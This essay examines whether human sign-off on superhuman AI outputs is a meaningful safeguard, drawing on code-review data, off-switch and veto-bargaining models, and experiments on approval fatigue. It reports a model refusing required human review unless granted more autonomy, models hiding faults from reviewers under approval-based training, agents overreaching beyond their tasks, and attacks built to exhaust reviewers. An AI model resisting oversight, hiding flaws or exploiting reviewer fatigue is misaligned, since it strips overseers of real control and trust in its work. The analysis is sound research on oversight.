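# Whether human sign-off should remain a required safeguard for superhuman AI outputs

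## What human sign-off is and what it is for

Human sign-off is a person's recorded approval, required before an AI system's output may take effect. Software teams required such approval for each other's work long before they required it for AI output. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague reads and approves it before it joins the shared code. In May 2026 the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the web browser, merged a change too large for a colleague to read in that way. Bun's lead, Jarred Sumner, had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. (Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, according to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Bun, 2026).) According to a Russian-language news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once for 11 days, and the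 finished change added more than a million lines. Fortune (2026) gives six days instead of 11. An engineer reading 400 lines an hour would need more than 2,500 hours to read it, which is over a year of full-time work.

Sumner relied on checks other than reading. One AI agent wrote code, two more looked for faults and another applied the fixes. Before the merge, Bun's old test suite passed on six platforms, with no test removed or skipped. The team later found 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) and reports that it has fixed them. Lockwood (2026), a sceptical programmer, pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that the new version still had no stable release by 27 July, although Anthropic was already running it inside its own coding tool, Claude Code.

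Suppose a company rule had required a named engineer to approve that change. She could have refused, and the company would have lost the translation. Or she could have signed after reading a small part of it, but it is unclear how much assurance her signature would then have given.

The *approver* is the person whose sign-off the rule requires. *Shallow review* is approval given without the ability or time to judge the output's content. A *superhuman output* is a plan, proof, program or decision that its approver could not have produced or fully evaluated without help. The same program may therefore be superhuman for a junior engineer and ordinary for a specialist.

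Sign-off is only one way of dividing work between a person and a machine. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a range of delegated authority, from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct action. Sign-off is in the middle of this range, where the AI prepares an action and a person must approve it before it happens.

### Four jobs for one signature

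People who require human sign-off rarely say what it is for. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price make this criticism of policymakers in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), and list nine reasons for putting a person into an automated decision. Four of these more or less account for most arguments about sign-off.

Most people think of human sign-off as a way to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once ran a system that accused benefit claimants of fraud without any human involvement, and Crootof and colleagues recount that an audit found 93% of its accusations to be wrong. Where a person had reviewed the accusation, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but the reviewers appear to have helped a good deal while still letting through many mistakes.

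**Authorising the act.** A signature turns a proposal into something an organisation has decided to do. An approver can perform this job while knowing little about the content, much as a finance director authorises the purchase of a machine she could not operate. What she needs is the standing to decide. Zhu and Cai separate the party who delegates a task, the operator who approves or takes over on that party's behalf, and the people whom the action affects, who may have delegated nothing. An operator's approval does not amount to those people's consent. (Whether the law also demands understanding from the approver is a separate matter.)

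Human sign-off assigns responsibility by identifying who answers for an output if something goes wrong. But that person may have had little control over the failure. In 2017 the American destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station was steering, partly because the display showed it in tiny type. Crootof and colleagues write that the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version of the same navigation system. An essay published by the software company Photoroom argues that in code review, too, an engineer who can only approve at the end carries responsibility without having had control, and that the lessons of a failure never reach anyone who could change the process.

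Sign-off is sometimes meant to slow things down, giving others time to object and tests time to finish. Expensive labour used to have a similar effect. Harjot Gill, whose company CodeRabbit sells AI code review, told Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, that product managers once had to choose carefully what to build because engineers' time cost so much, and that this constraint has gone. A pause does not strictly need an approver, though, since a timer could also impose one.

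In practice, different people and tools can do these jobs. In the Bun case, the tests and the fault-finding agents did most of the error-catching, while a signature from Sumner could still have authorised the merge and made him answerable for it. *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026) suggests that the trouble may come less from AI's effect on code review than from teams having used review to solve the wrong problems. The argument for abolishing sign-off because reviewers miss too much concerns only the first of the four jobs.

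### Approving an output, a plan or a goal

What the approver signs off on matters as much as why she does it. She may approve an *output*, in this case the million lines of code. She may approve a *plan*, such as a proposal to translate the program file by file, with two agents checking each piece and the old tests as the standard. She may also approve a *goal*, such as a Rust version of Bun that behaves as before and costs less than a certain sum to produce.

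A reviewer has less to read when she approves a plan instead of an output, and less still when she approves a goal, but each step leaves more undecided. Approving an output covers only that output. If she approves a plan, she also trusts the AI to carry it out as written. If she approves a goal, she accepts in advance any method the AI finds, except those she thought to forbid. For instance, an agent asked to make the tests pass could delete them, which is why it mattered that none had disappeared from Bun's suite.

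Work at the AI companies has already moved up these steps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years.

### Why review fails

An approver can fail because she has too much to review, because she has too little time for a particular item, or because the content is too difficult for her to judge. People tend to call all three problems a "bottleneck", but they need different remedies.

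The growing volume of code is the easiest trend to document. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 2,500 merged code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta the lines in each change rose by 106% over a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%. If both figures describe the same work, each developer now produces about three times as many lines to review (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within a day is falling.

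Better AI does not necessarily relieve this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by 50% (3 × ½ = 1.5), even though each individual review has become more reliable.

Lack of time is a different shortage, since it can make review fail even when the reviewer has only one change to look at. Code review once worked because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, which Osmani (2026) calls a happy accident in *Agentic Code Review*. An agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph, and the reviewer feels pressure to hurry if colleagues are waiting for the merge. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and managers that Kerner reports, only 26% were very confident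 that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones. The answers do not show whether people lacked the time or the ability to understand the code.

Neither of these failures is new. A customs office can have too many parcels, and a newspaper editor can have too little time before printing. Institutions deal with such problems by hiring, sampling, extending deadlines, or reserving people's attention for the cases that matter most. Using AI to help with review may not help reviewers keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026), a study of 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company, found no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up.

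The failure peculiar to superhuman outputs is that the approver cannot understand what she is approving, even with more time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) shows how this can happen even in ordinary prose. An AI-written police analysis can mislead even when every statement in it is true, because it omits relevant evidence or connects correct facts with faulty reasoning. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what should have been included, which nearly requires being able to do the analysis herself. The usual remedy is to find a better-qualified approver, which works only until the AI surpasses every approver available.

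AI already outperforms skilled humans at some tasks. Anthropic reports that by April 2026 Claude could make a piece of AI training code run about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. In October, Newman (2026) judged in *Anthropic's Scion* that current AI was superhumanly fast but not superhumanly intelligent, and for everyday software that still seems about right. The Bun change fits his description, since it translated a known program and a good Rust programmer could probably have followed any one file. Much of the evidence from code review is therefore about the volume of code and the time needed to review it, and should be applied with care to outputs whose content is superhuman.

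### Why an obedient AI does not remove the problem

Sign-off can fail even when the AI does exactly what the approver decides, because the quality of the result still depends on the quality of her decision. Suppose she accepts a plan to delete "inactive" customer accounts without realising that the plan's definition includes everyone who logs in once a year to do their taxes. An obedient AI, working correctly, will carry out her mistake and delete those accounts. Wrongly rejecting a good proposal also causes a loss, but one that is harder to see.

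Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that catastrophic behaviour does not imply a malevolent machine, and that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended. An AI could warn its approver that the definition looks wrong. That would help, but the protection would then come from the AI's judgement and candour, and an approver without the relevant expertise would still have to decide whether to believe the warning.

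Disobedience is not a good alternative. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reproduces a test in which a model sorted legal documents into those a client may withhold from the other side and those it must hand over. When told that a person would have to approve every decision, the model argued that human reviewers already agreed with it 99.1% of the time and that checking 412,000 documents again would add weeks or months. It then refused to comply unless it received more autonomy. The model had a point about the delay. But if that agreement rate held across the whole set, reviewers would disagree with it on about 3,700 documents, and one wrongly disclosed document can matter a great deal in a lawsuit. In any case, the model had no authority to decide whether to accept that risk.

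### The positions

One position is to keep a person as the final authority even where the review is shallow. Its defenders can concede that the approver will miss most subtle faults. She can still stop plainly unacceptable outputs, she has the standing to authorise, and somebody remains answerable. Crootof and colleagues observe that a regulator may want a person in the decision whether or not this improves performance. The worry is that everyone will mistake an ineffective signature for a safeguard. Zhu and Cai warn against the similar error of treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

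Others would have people approve goals, deciding what is worth doing and within what limits, and leave the means to the AI. Murphy-Hill found reviewers already shifting towards design and intent, and the developers in that study counted moving the burden of review earlier in the process among the most useful strategies. Approving goals also answers the complaint about responsibility without control, since the approver shapes the work before it exists. But harm often comes from the means, and a short statement of a goal can leave many possible means unstated. People may also lose their present advantage in choosing goals, which Anthropic describes as holding "for now".

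Another proposal replaces the human reader with automated checks that test an output against a precise standard, AI monitors that allow or block another model's actions, and critics, which are models asked to find and argue for flaws. The Claude Code team works largely this way. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, and according to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a classifier decides whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people, though changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled and the share that the team had to reverse fell by more than 40%. These are the company's own figures, and counting reversals misses faults that nobody has noticed. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, emphasizes giving agents the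 means to prove their work with evidence. *Flow-by-Flow*, however, argues that delegated checking must itself be checked, and that as long as a person is accountable, the chain of checks ends with a human reviewer of limited capacity.

The last position is to limit the AI to outputs that people can check. In *When I reject AI code even if it works*, Brasil (2026) rejects working code when he cannot explain its approach in his own words, or when the change is bigger than the problem. At the institutional level, Relins and Birks similarly favor simpler technology and want to pause the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there is adequate evidence about it. Sign-off would then keep its ordinary meaning, because the approver would understand what she signed. But people would give up whatever the AI could have done beyond that limit. For example, Sumner estimated that translating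 Bun by hand would take three developers about a year.

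## When an approver who knows less should keep a veto

School districts in Oregon and New York must put their spending plans to local voters, who usually know less than the district about what its schools need. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, uses this as an example of a *veto*, because the voters can reject a plan but cannot replace it with their own. A person who must approve a superhuman AI's output is in much the same position. Whether her veto helps depends partly on how well she can tell good proposals from bad ones, and partly on how the veto changes what the AI proposes.

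### What a reviewer has to achieve

Suppose an AI produces many outputs of the same kind, and a share p of them are bad. Each bad one causes harm L if it takes effect, and each good one has value V. The approver's *detection rate*, d, is the share of bad outputs she rejects. Her *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of good outputs she rejects. Each review causes a loss of c, which covers her time and the delay.

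If nobody reviews anything, the average output is worth (1 − p)V − pL. With a reviewer it is worth (1 − p)(1 − f)V − p(1 − d)L − c, because bad outputs now take effect only when she misses them, and she also blocks some good ones. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that sign-off pays if

pdL − (1 − p)fV − c > 0.

The first term is the harm she prevents, and the second is the value she throws away by mistake.

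Suppose a company's AI submits software changes, 2% of which are bad. A bad change costs the company $20,000 and a good one is worth $1,000. The engineer who reviews them catches 60% of the bad changes, wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones and costs $100 per change. On average she prevents $240 of harm per change (0.02 × 0.6 × 20,000) and loses $49 of value (0.98 × 0.05 × 1,000). After paying for her time, the company is $91 better off per change. If the changes become too difficult for her and she catches only 10% of the bad ones, she prevents $40 of harm and each review loses the company $109. For the company to break even, she would have to catch about 37% of the bad changes.

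An approver who cannot tell good from bad at all may still reject some outputs, perhaps because they look odd or very long. But she rejects both kinds equally often, so d = f, and the inequality becomes

f[pL − (1 − p)V] − c > 0.

The bracket is positive only if the average output does more harm than good. If it does, the company should refuse every output. This prevents more harm than refusing a fraction f of them, and it needs no reviewer.

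So it is not enough for sign-off to beat accepting everything. It must also beat refusing everything. If we ignore the cost of review, it beats both only when

f/d < pL / ((1 − p)V) < (1 − f)/(1 − d).

The middle term is the ratio of the expected harm from bad outputs to the expected value of good ones. For the engineer who catches 60% of bad outputs, sign-off is the best policy when this ratio is between about 0.08 and 2.4. If she catches only 10%, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 1.06, and it disappears when d = f. A poor reviewer therefore helps only when the expected harm and expected value are roughly similar.

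The argument that high stakes call for a human check is weaker when the company loses money even with a reviewer. Suppose a bad change costs $200,000 instead of $20,000. Even the reviewer who catches 10% of bad changes now improves the company's position by $251 per change, but the average change still loses $2,769, so the company would do better to stop using the AI. The same is true with the engineer who catches 60%, although the loss is smaller ($769). High stakes are a reason to want a good reviewer, and not to run the system if nobody can supply one.

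A reported detection rate can also overstate how much harm a reviewer prevents. Someone who catches nine trivial faults but misses a tenth that does nearly all the damage has a detection rate of 90% by count, yet she has prevented hardly any harm. If the AI can submit the same bad change three times and each review is independent, a reviewer who catches 60% will let it through at least once with probability 78%. The detection rate d has to be measured in practice. A person's right to refuse an output whatever the payoff is a separate ground for sign-off, which this arithmetic does not address.

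### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study the same problem from the machine's side, asking when a robot that aims only to benefit a person would benefit her more by letting her switch it off.

The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without her approval, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

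A rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. Without her, the robot can only act or stop, whichever is better on average, and this is worth max(E[U], 0). The value of waiting is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The expected gain from letting the human veto an action is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action might turn out either good or bad. Consulting her has no downside, and her decision in effect reveals whether U, the action's value to her, is positive or negative.

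For example, if U is +1 with probability 90% and −5 with probability 10%, acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. If the robot waits for a person who judges perfectly, it avoids the loss, so waiting is worth 0.9, which is 0.5 more than acting at once.

This depends entirely on her knowing U, which is in doubt when the output is superhuman. Suppose she judges correctly with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.9q − 0.5(1 − q) = 1.4q − 0.5, which exceeds the 0.4 from acting without asking only if q is above about 0.64. Below that, the robot serves her better by not asking. The approval inequality gives the same threshold with p = 0.1, L = 5, V = 1, d = q, f = 1 − q and no review cost.

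An approver's accuracy should be measured separately for good and bad actions, because a person who approves everything is right 90% of the time in this example and contributes nothing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the human one probability of choosing well when the action is good (1 − f here) and another when it is bad (d here).

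As the AI improves, the approver must be more accurate to justify keeping a veto. If the chance of a bad action falls from 10% to 5% and the payoffs stay the same, she must be right 79% of the time instead of 64%. At 1%, she must be right 95% of the time. Meanwhile, the AI's actions are probably becoming harder to judge. The required accuracy stays low only if the rare failures grow more damaging. For instance, it is about 66% with a 1% chance of losing 50.

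Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for human error, but they assume that the human makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. With their noise parameter set to 1, she would wrongly stop the +1 action 27% of the time but allow the −5 action less than 1% of the time, so it would still be worth waiting for her decision. This assumption seems reasonable for a passenger who sees her car heading for a wall, but much less so for someone checking a long program, where how hard a flaw is to see may have nothing to do with how much damage it does. Their example of a person who should not have the switch at all is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

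### When the AI knows things the approver does not

In the original game the person knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI does not. The AI has checked the deletion code and knows whether it suits the old version or the new one, which she does not know. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

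| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always waits for the user's decision, she does best by refusing on version 1.0 and allowing on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. So even when the AI shares the user's payoff exactly and the user is perfectly rational, the AI does best by sometimes bypassing her.

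The payoff would rise further, to 2, if the user told the AI which version she had and left the decision to it. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other side can safely decide alone. They also prove that an AI can always wait for a person who knows everything it knows, and never needs to wait for a person who knows nothing extra. Between these extremes, giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make it optimal for the AI to wait less often.

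The case for sign-off therefore depends on whether the approver knows something the AI doesn't, such as what her customers will tolerate or what she wants. But a yes or no at the end is a poor way to convey this, and she would often do better to tell the AI before it starts.

It would be unwise to let an AI apply these results to itself, because the calculation uses the AI's own beliefs. Suppose it puts the chance of the −5 outcome at 1% when the true figure is 10%, and the approver is right 80% of the time. The AI would calculate that she needs to be right 95% of the time to be worth asking, and would conclude that asking her is a waste, when it would actually gain 0.22 on average. The model that objected to human review of its legal documents because reviewers nearly always agreed with it used similar reasoning. A fixed rule that requires sign-off protects against this overconfidence, though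 it also forces the AI to wait when waiting really is a waste.

### Formal authority and real authority

In all the versions so far, the person and the machine have the same payoff. Economists who study organisations usually start by worrying about a subordinate who knows more than the boss and wants something slightly different.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss can have full formal authority but little real authority. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her, and her subordinate's preferred project is worth 60 to her on average. Some other projects would be disastrous, and she cannot tell which unless she studies them. If she hasn't, approving his proposal brings her 60 on average, refusing it brings nothing, and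 picking a project herself risks disaster. She therefore approves his proposal, so he effectively makes the decision even though she could overrule him.

The same model explains why she may not investigate at all. Her gain from investigating is the value of her favourite project, 100, minus what she would expect to get without investigating. If the subordinate has a proposal 90% of the time and his proposals are worth 60 to her, the gain is 100 − 0.9 × 60 = 46. If he has one 99% of the time and his proposals are worth 95 to her, it is only about 6. Shallow review is then a sensible response to a good subordinate, but it leaves her relying on an estimate of his quality that she has stopped checking.

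Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency have the same effect. In one of their examples, outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they weren't involved before receiving it. Aghion and Tirole also argue that a subordinate whom the boss often overrules has less reason to look for good projects, though this is probably less of a problem with an AI.

*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) models a yes-or-no decision in which a better-informed agent reports to an approver. The agent has evidence about whether a project is good. Both lose the same amount from a bad project, but he gains more than she does from a good one, so he is more willing to accept a doubtful project. An approver with no information of her own ends up either following every recommendation or rejecting everything. She follows him if his bias is small, or if the project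 looked worth accepting before he reported. Either way, her own judgement doesn't separate one proposal from another, and her veto is as useless as when d = f. If she has evidence of her own (in this model, as good as his), she does better by hearing his report and keeping the decision than by handing it over.

### Why economists disagree about the veto

Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) found that keeping a veto usually leaves the less-informed party worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Even if that party never uses the veto, the agent knows it might be used and changes his proposals accordingly.

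*Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation* (Lubensky and Schmidbauer, 2016) solves a case in which the approver knows less than the agent. Suppose the right size for a project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the agent knows it. He always wants the project 10 larger than the approver does. If she refuses his proposal, the size stays at 50. Under full delegation, every project is 10 too large.

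Suppose she has a veto and the right size is 55. If the agent openly proposed 65, she would infer the right size and refuse, because 50 is only 5 away from what she wants and 65 is 10 away. In the most informative equilibrium, he instead proposes 70 whenever the right size is between 50 and 70. She can then infer only that the right size averages 60, which makes 70 no worse for her than 50, so she accepts. Projects are still 10 too large on average, but the errors vary more, and the average squared error rises from 100 to about 113. Lubensky and Schmidbauer apply this to doctors who gain from overtreating. A patient's power to refuse gives such a doctor a reason to misstate the diagnosis, and the patient may lose more from the bad information than from the extra treatment.

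This loss disappears when the choice is only yes or no, as in Garfagnini and colleagues' model, because the agent doesn't propose a size and so can't exaggerate it. So Dessein's objection applies more to an AI that decides how large or ambitious its plan should be than to one that submits a finished proof.

Whether a veto is better than full delegation also depends on the size of the conflict of interest. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) restates a threshold from Dessein. By that threshold, full delegation is better in this example as long as the agent wants no more than about 17 extra. Beyond that, the veto is better, provided the approver is not too averse to risk.

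Marino comes to the opposite conclusion. In his model, a veto beats delegation no matter how far preferences diverge, provided that it leads the agent to drop low-quality proposals he would otherwise have carried out and that such proposals are common enough. Lubensky and Schmidbauer trace the disagreement to assumptions about how often each kind of case arises. If nearly all the true sizes in the example lay between 40 and 50, the veto would hold those projects at 50, whereas an agent free to choose would make them 50 to 60. The veto would then be better than delegation, even with the same preferences.

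Mylovanov gives more weight to what happens after a refusal. If the approver can choose that outcome in advance, then under fairly general conditions a veto can do as well as any other arrangement without payments. In the example, she would set it at 90. The agent would get what he wants up to 90 but never more than that, and the average squared error would fall to about 87. For an AI's proposals, a veto is worth much more when refusal means that an older, tested program keeps running than when it means that a patient goes without treatment.

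### The deterrent value of a veto

The approval inequality leaves out Marino's effect because it holds the share of bad outputs fixed. If the veto leads the AI to withhold a share s of its bad outputs, the effective detection rate becomes s + (1 − s)d. The engineer who caught only 10% of bad changes needed 37% to break even, and she reaches that if her veto leads the AI to withhold about 30% of them. Most of her contribution would then come from bad changes the AI withheld, which a count of the faults she rejects would miss.

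But deterrence depends on detection. Suppose the proposer gains g if the approver accepts a bad output and loses k if the approver rejects it. If the approver detects bad outputs with probability d, submitting one is worthwhile whenever (1 − d)g > dk. At a detection rate of 10%, the loss from a rejection must be more than nine times the gain from an approval to deter the proposer.

A veto can make the proposer less careful. Garfagnini and colleagues find that an agent supports weaker projects when the approver must also vote for them than when he decides alone, because he can count on her to stop some of the bad ones.

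An approver can benefit when the proposer is unsure what she will accept. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a proposer who does not know which proposals the approver will reject. If the risk of a veto is high enough, he does best by letting her choose anything between the status quo and his own ideal, and she often gets exactly what she wants. If he is more confident that she agrees with him, he offers her less choice. Her advantage comes from knowing which result she prefers, and she does not need to know how to produce it. This makes the model one of the more hopeful ones for an approver facing a superhuman proposer, provided she can tell what result each option will have.

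### A proposer that cares only about the decision

The agents in Dessein's setting want an outcome that depends on the facts. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, consider an agent who cares only about what the approver decides, like a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. They find that the best arrangement available to the approver is then an unusual kind of veto.

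In their example, a mild policy suits one situation and an aggressive policy suits another. The two situations are equally likely, and only the adviser knows which one holds. A suitable policy is worth 1 to the approver, an unsuitable one −3, and no change 0. The adviser gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from no change, in either situation. Without his information, she should change nothing. But if she promises always to approve the mild policy, and to approve the aggressive one only if a coin lands heads, both proposals are worth 1 to him on average, so he gains nothing by lying. If he proposes the suitable policy each time, her average payoff is 3/4.

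Under this scheme, she vetoes only suitable policies. These vetoes are all false alarms by the approval inequality, but they make the adviser's proposals informative. The scheme works only if she commits to it beforehand, because once he has honestly proposed the aggressive policy, she has every reason to approve it. A person would find that commitment hard to keep, but software could toss the coin for her.

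It is also fragile. If the adviser actually values the aggressive policy at 3, he will propose it every time, and her average payoff will fall to −1/2, which is worse than never listening to him.

To match any of these agents with an AI trained to win approval is an inference, since the economists were not writing about AI. Hu and Lei's adviser seems the closest. Dessein's agent wants a result that follows the facts and is merely somewhat too large, so his knowledge mostly works in the approver's favour. Training that rewards approval does not guarantee this, because a sound plan earns the same reward as an unsound plan that the approver takes to be sound. (Developers also train on tests and other automatic scores, so a system that seeks nothing but approval is an extreme case.)

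Hu and Lei's remedy does not carry over well to AI systems, because the approver would have to know exactly how much each decision is worth to the system. I know of no way to measure that so precisely in a trained model.

 

A veto can still deter faults, but training can deter only the faults that reviewers see. If reviewers reject 90% of obvious faults and none of the hidden ones, the system can earn as much reward by hiding its obvious faults as by avoiding them. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work by Lang and others, in which people's limited view of a model's work during training could lead to output that looked good but had hidden flaws. Whether the system avoids faults or hides them, the approver finds less to reject, so she cannot tell from a falling rejection rate whether the outputs have improved.

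An approver who cannot judge a proposal may do better to ask for evidence she can check. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which even a wholly uninformed boss keeps some power. One of the candidate projects would harm her and she does not know which, but her subordinate can supply evidence that she can verify. She can therefore protect herself by vetoing any proposal that comes without proof that it is not the harmful one.

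## What human reviewers catch in AI work

Coding agents such as Claude Code run commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, each command runs only if the user approves it at a permission prompt, a small form of sign-off repeated dozens or hundreds of times a day. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing manual mode with *auto mode*, in which an automated check reviews each command and blocks the risky ones. Before the switch, the company compared the check with human approvers, and in doing so measured how many bad commands people reject.

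### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the main experiment. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

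The testers rejected the command 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

For a company that already relies on human approval, adding the automated check would raise the share of these commands it catches from 13.6% to 89.6%. If it already had the automated check, adding human approval would raise that share from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people caught only six commands that the check missed. If each session contained 50 prompts, the testers would have had to respond to more than 50,000 prompts to catch those six.

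The testers were also worse at catching the commands that auto mode missed. They rejected about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce, so some commands seem to be hard for both.

There are several reasons not to read too much into the 13.6%. Anthropic sells the product that the result favours. The testers had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing that someone was evaluating them could have had the opposite effect. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either side in this experiment, and without one nobody can work out from the approval inequality whether either check was worth having. (A check that blocked every command would have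 scored 100%.)

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the same conclusion, but a model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

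The experiment's most important limit is that its commands were clearly dangerous, and a professional who stopped to read one would presumably have refused it. The experiment therefore measures whether approvers pay attention, and is weak evidence about outputs whose faults they could not recognise even if they read every line. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems its customers' live services run on. That advice is consistent with the experiment if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

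### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the decline of attention in people asked to approve many things in a row. Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Fatigue also cannot explain all the misses, since even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

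In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because careful reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they can say no. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands or run it with all permission checks off, and that a quarter of interactive sessions now start with the checks off.

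*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of things going wrong and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had switched to approving everything automatically, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the file.

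*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than trust. A long record of approvals therefore may not justify letting an agent do more. A tool that learned a user's preferences from such a record could be learning from requests she approved without reading. The paper also notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so one refused action can lead to several further requests.

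Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. It also cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

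### Why other experiments find higher detection rates

People do much better in some experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 11 actions that were necessary for its tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and mistakenly blocked 5.9% of the necessary actions.

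So amateurs detected more than four times as large a share as Anthropic's professionals. Expertise can hardly explain the difference. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, and more than a third of those described something the agent should not have been doing, so they had reason to stay alert. The prompts described consequences in plain language. Participants only had to compare each action with what they had asked for, which they knew better than the agent did. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes from their own point of view. 30 of the 34 participants let the agent telephone the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that item, participants blocked 68% of the unwanted actions.

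In another group, a model screened the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven cases of overreach and only three necessary actions. The participants then approved 46% of the overreach. If the model had blocked every action it referred, no overreach would have got through, though three necessary actions would also have been blocked. Giving a person the final decision can therefore let through much of the overreach that an automated check has caught.

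What reviewers catch also depends on the design of the approval prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before them. Suppose a user tells an agent to send her auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoices, and the user can't tell this from the prompt, however carefully she reads it.

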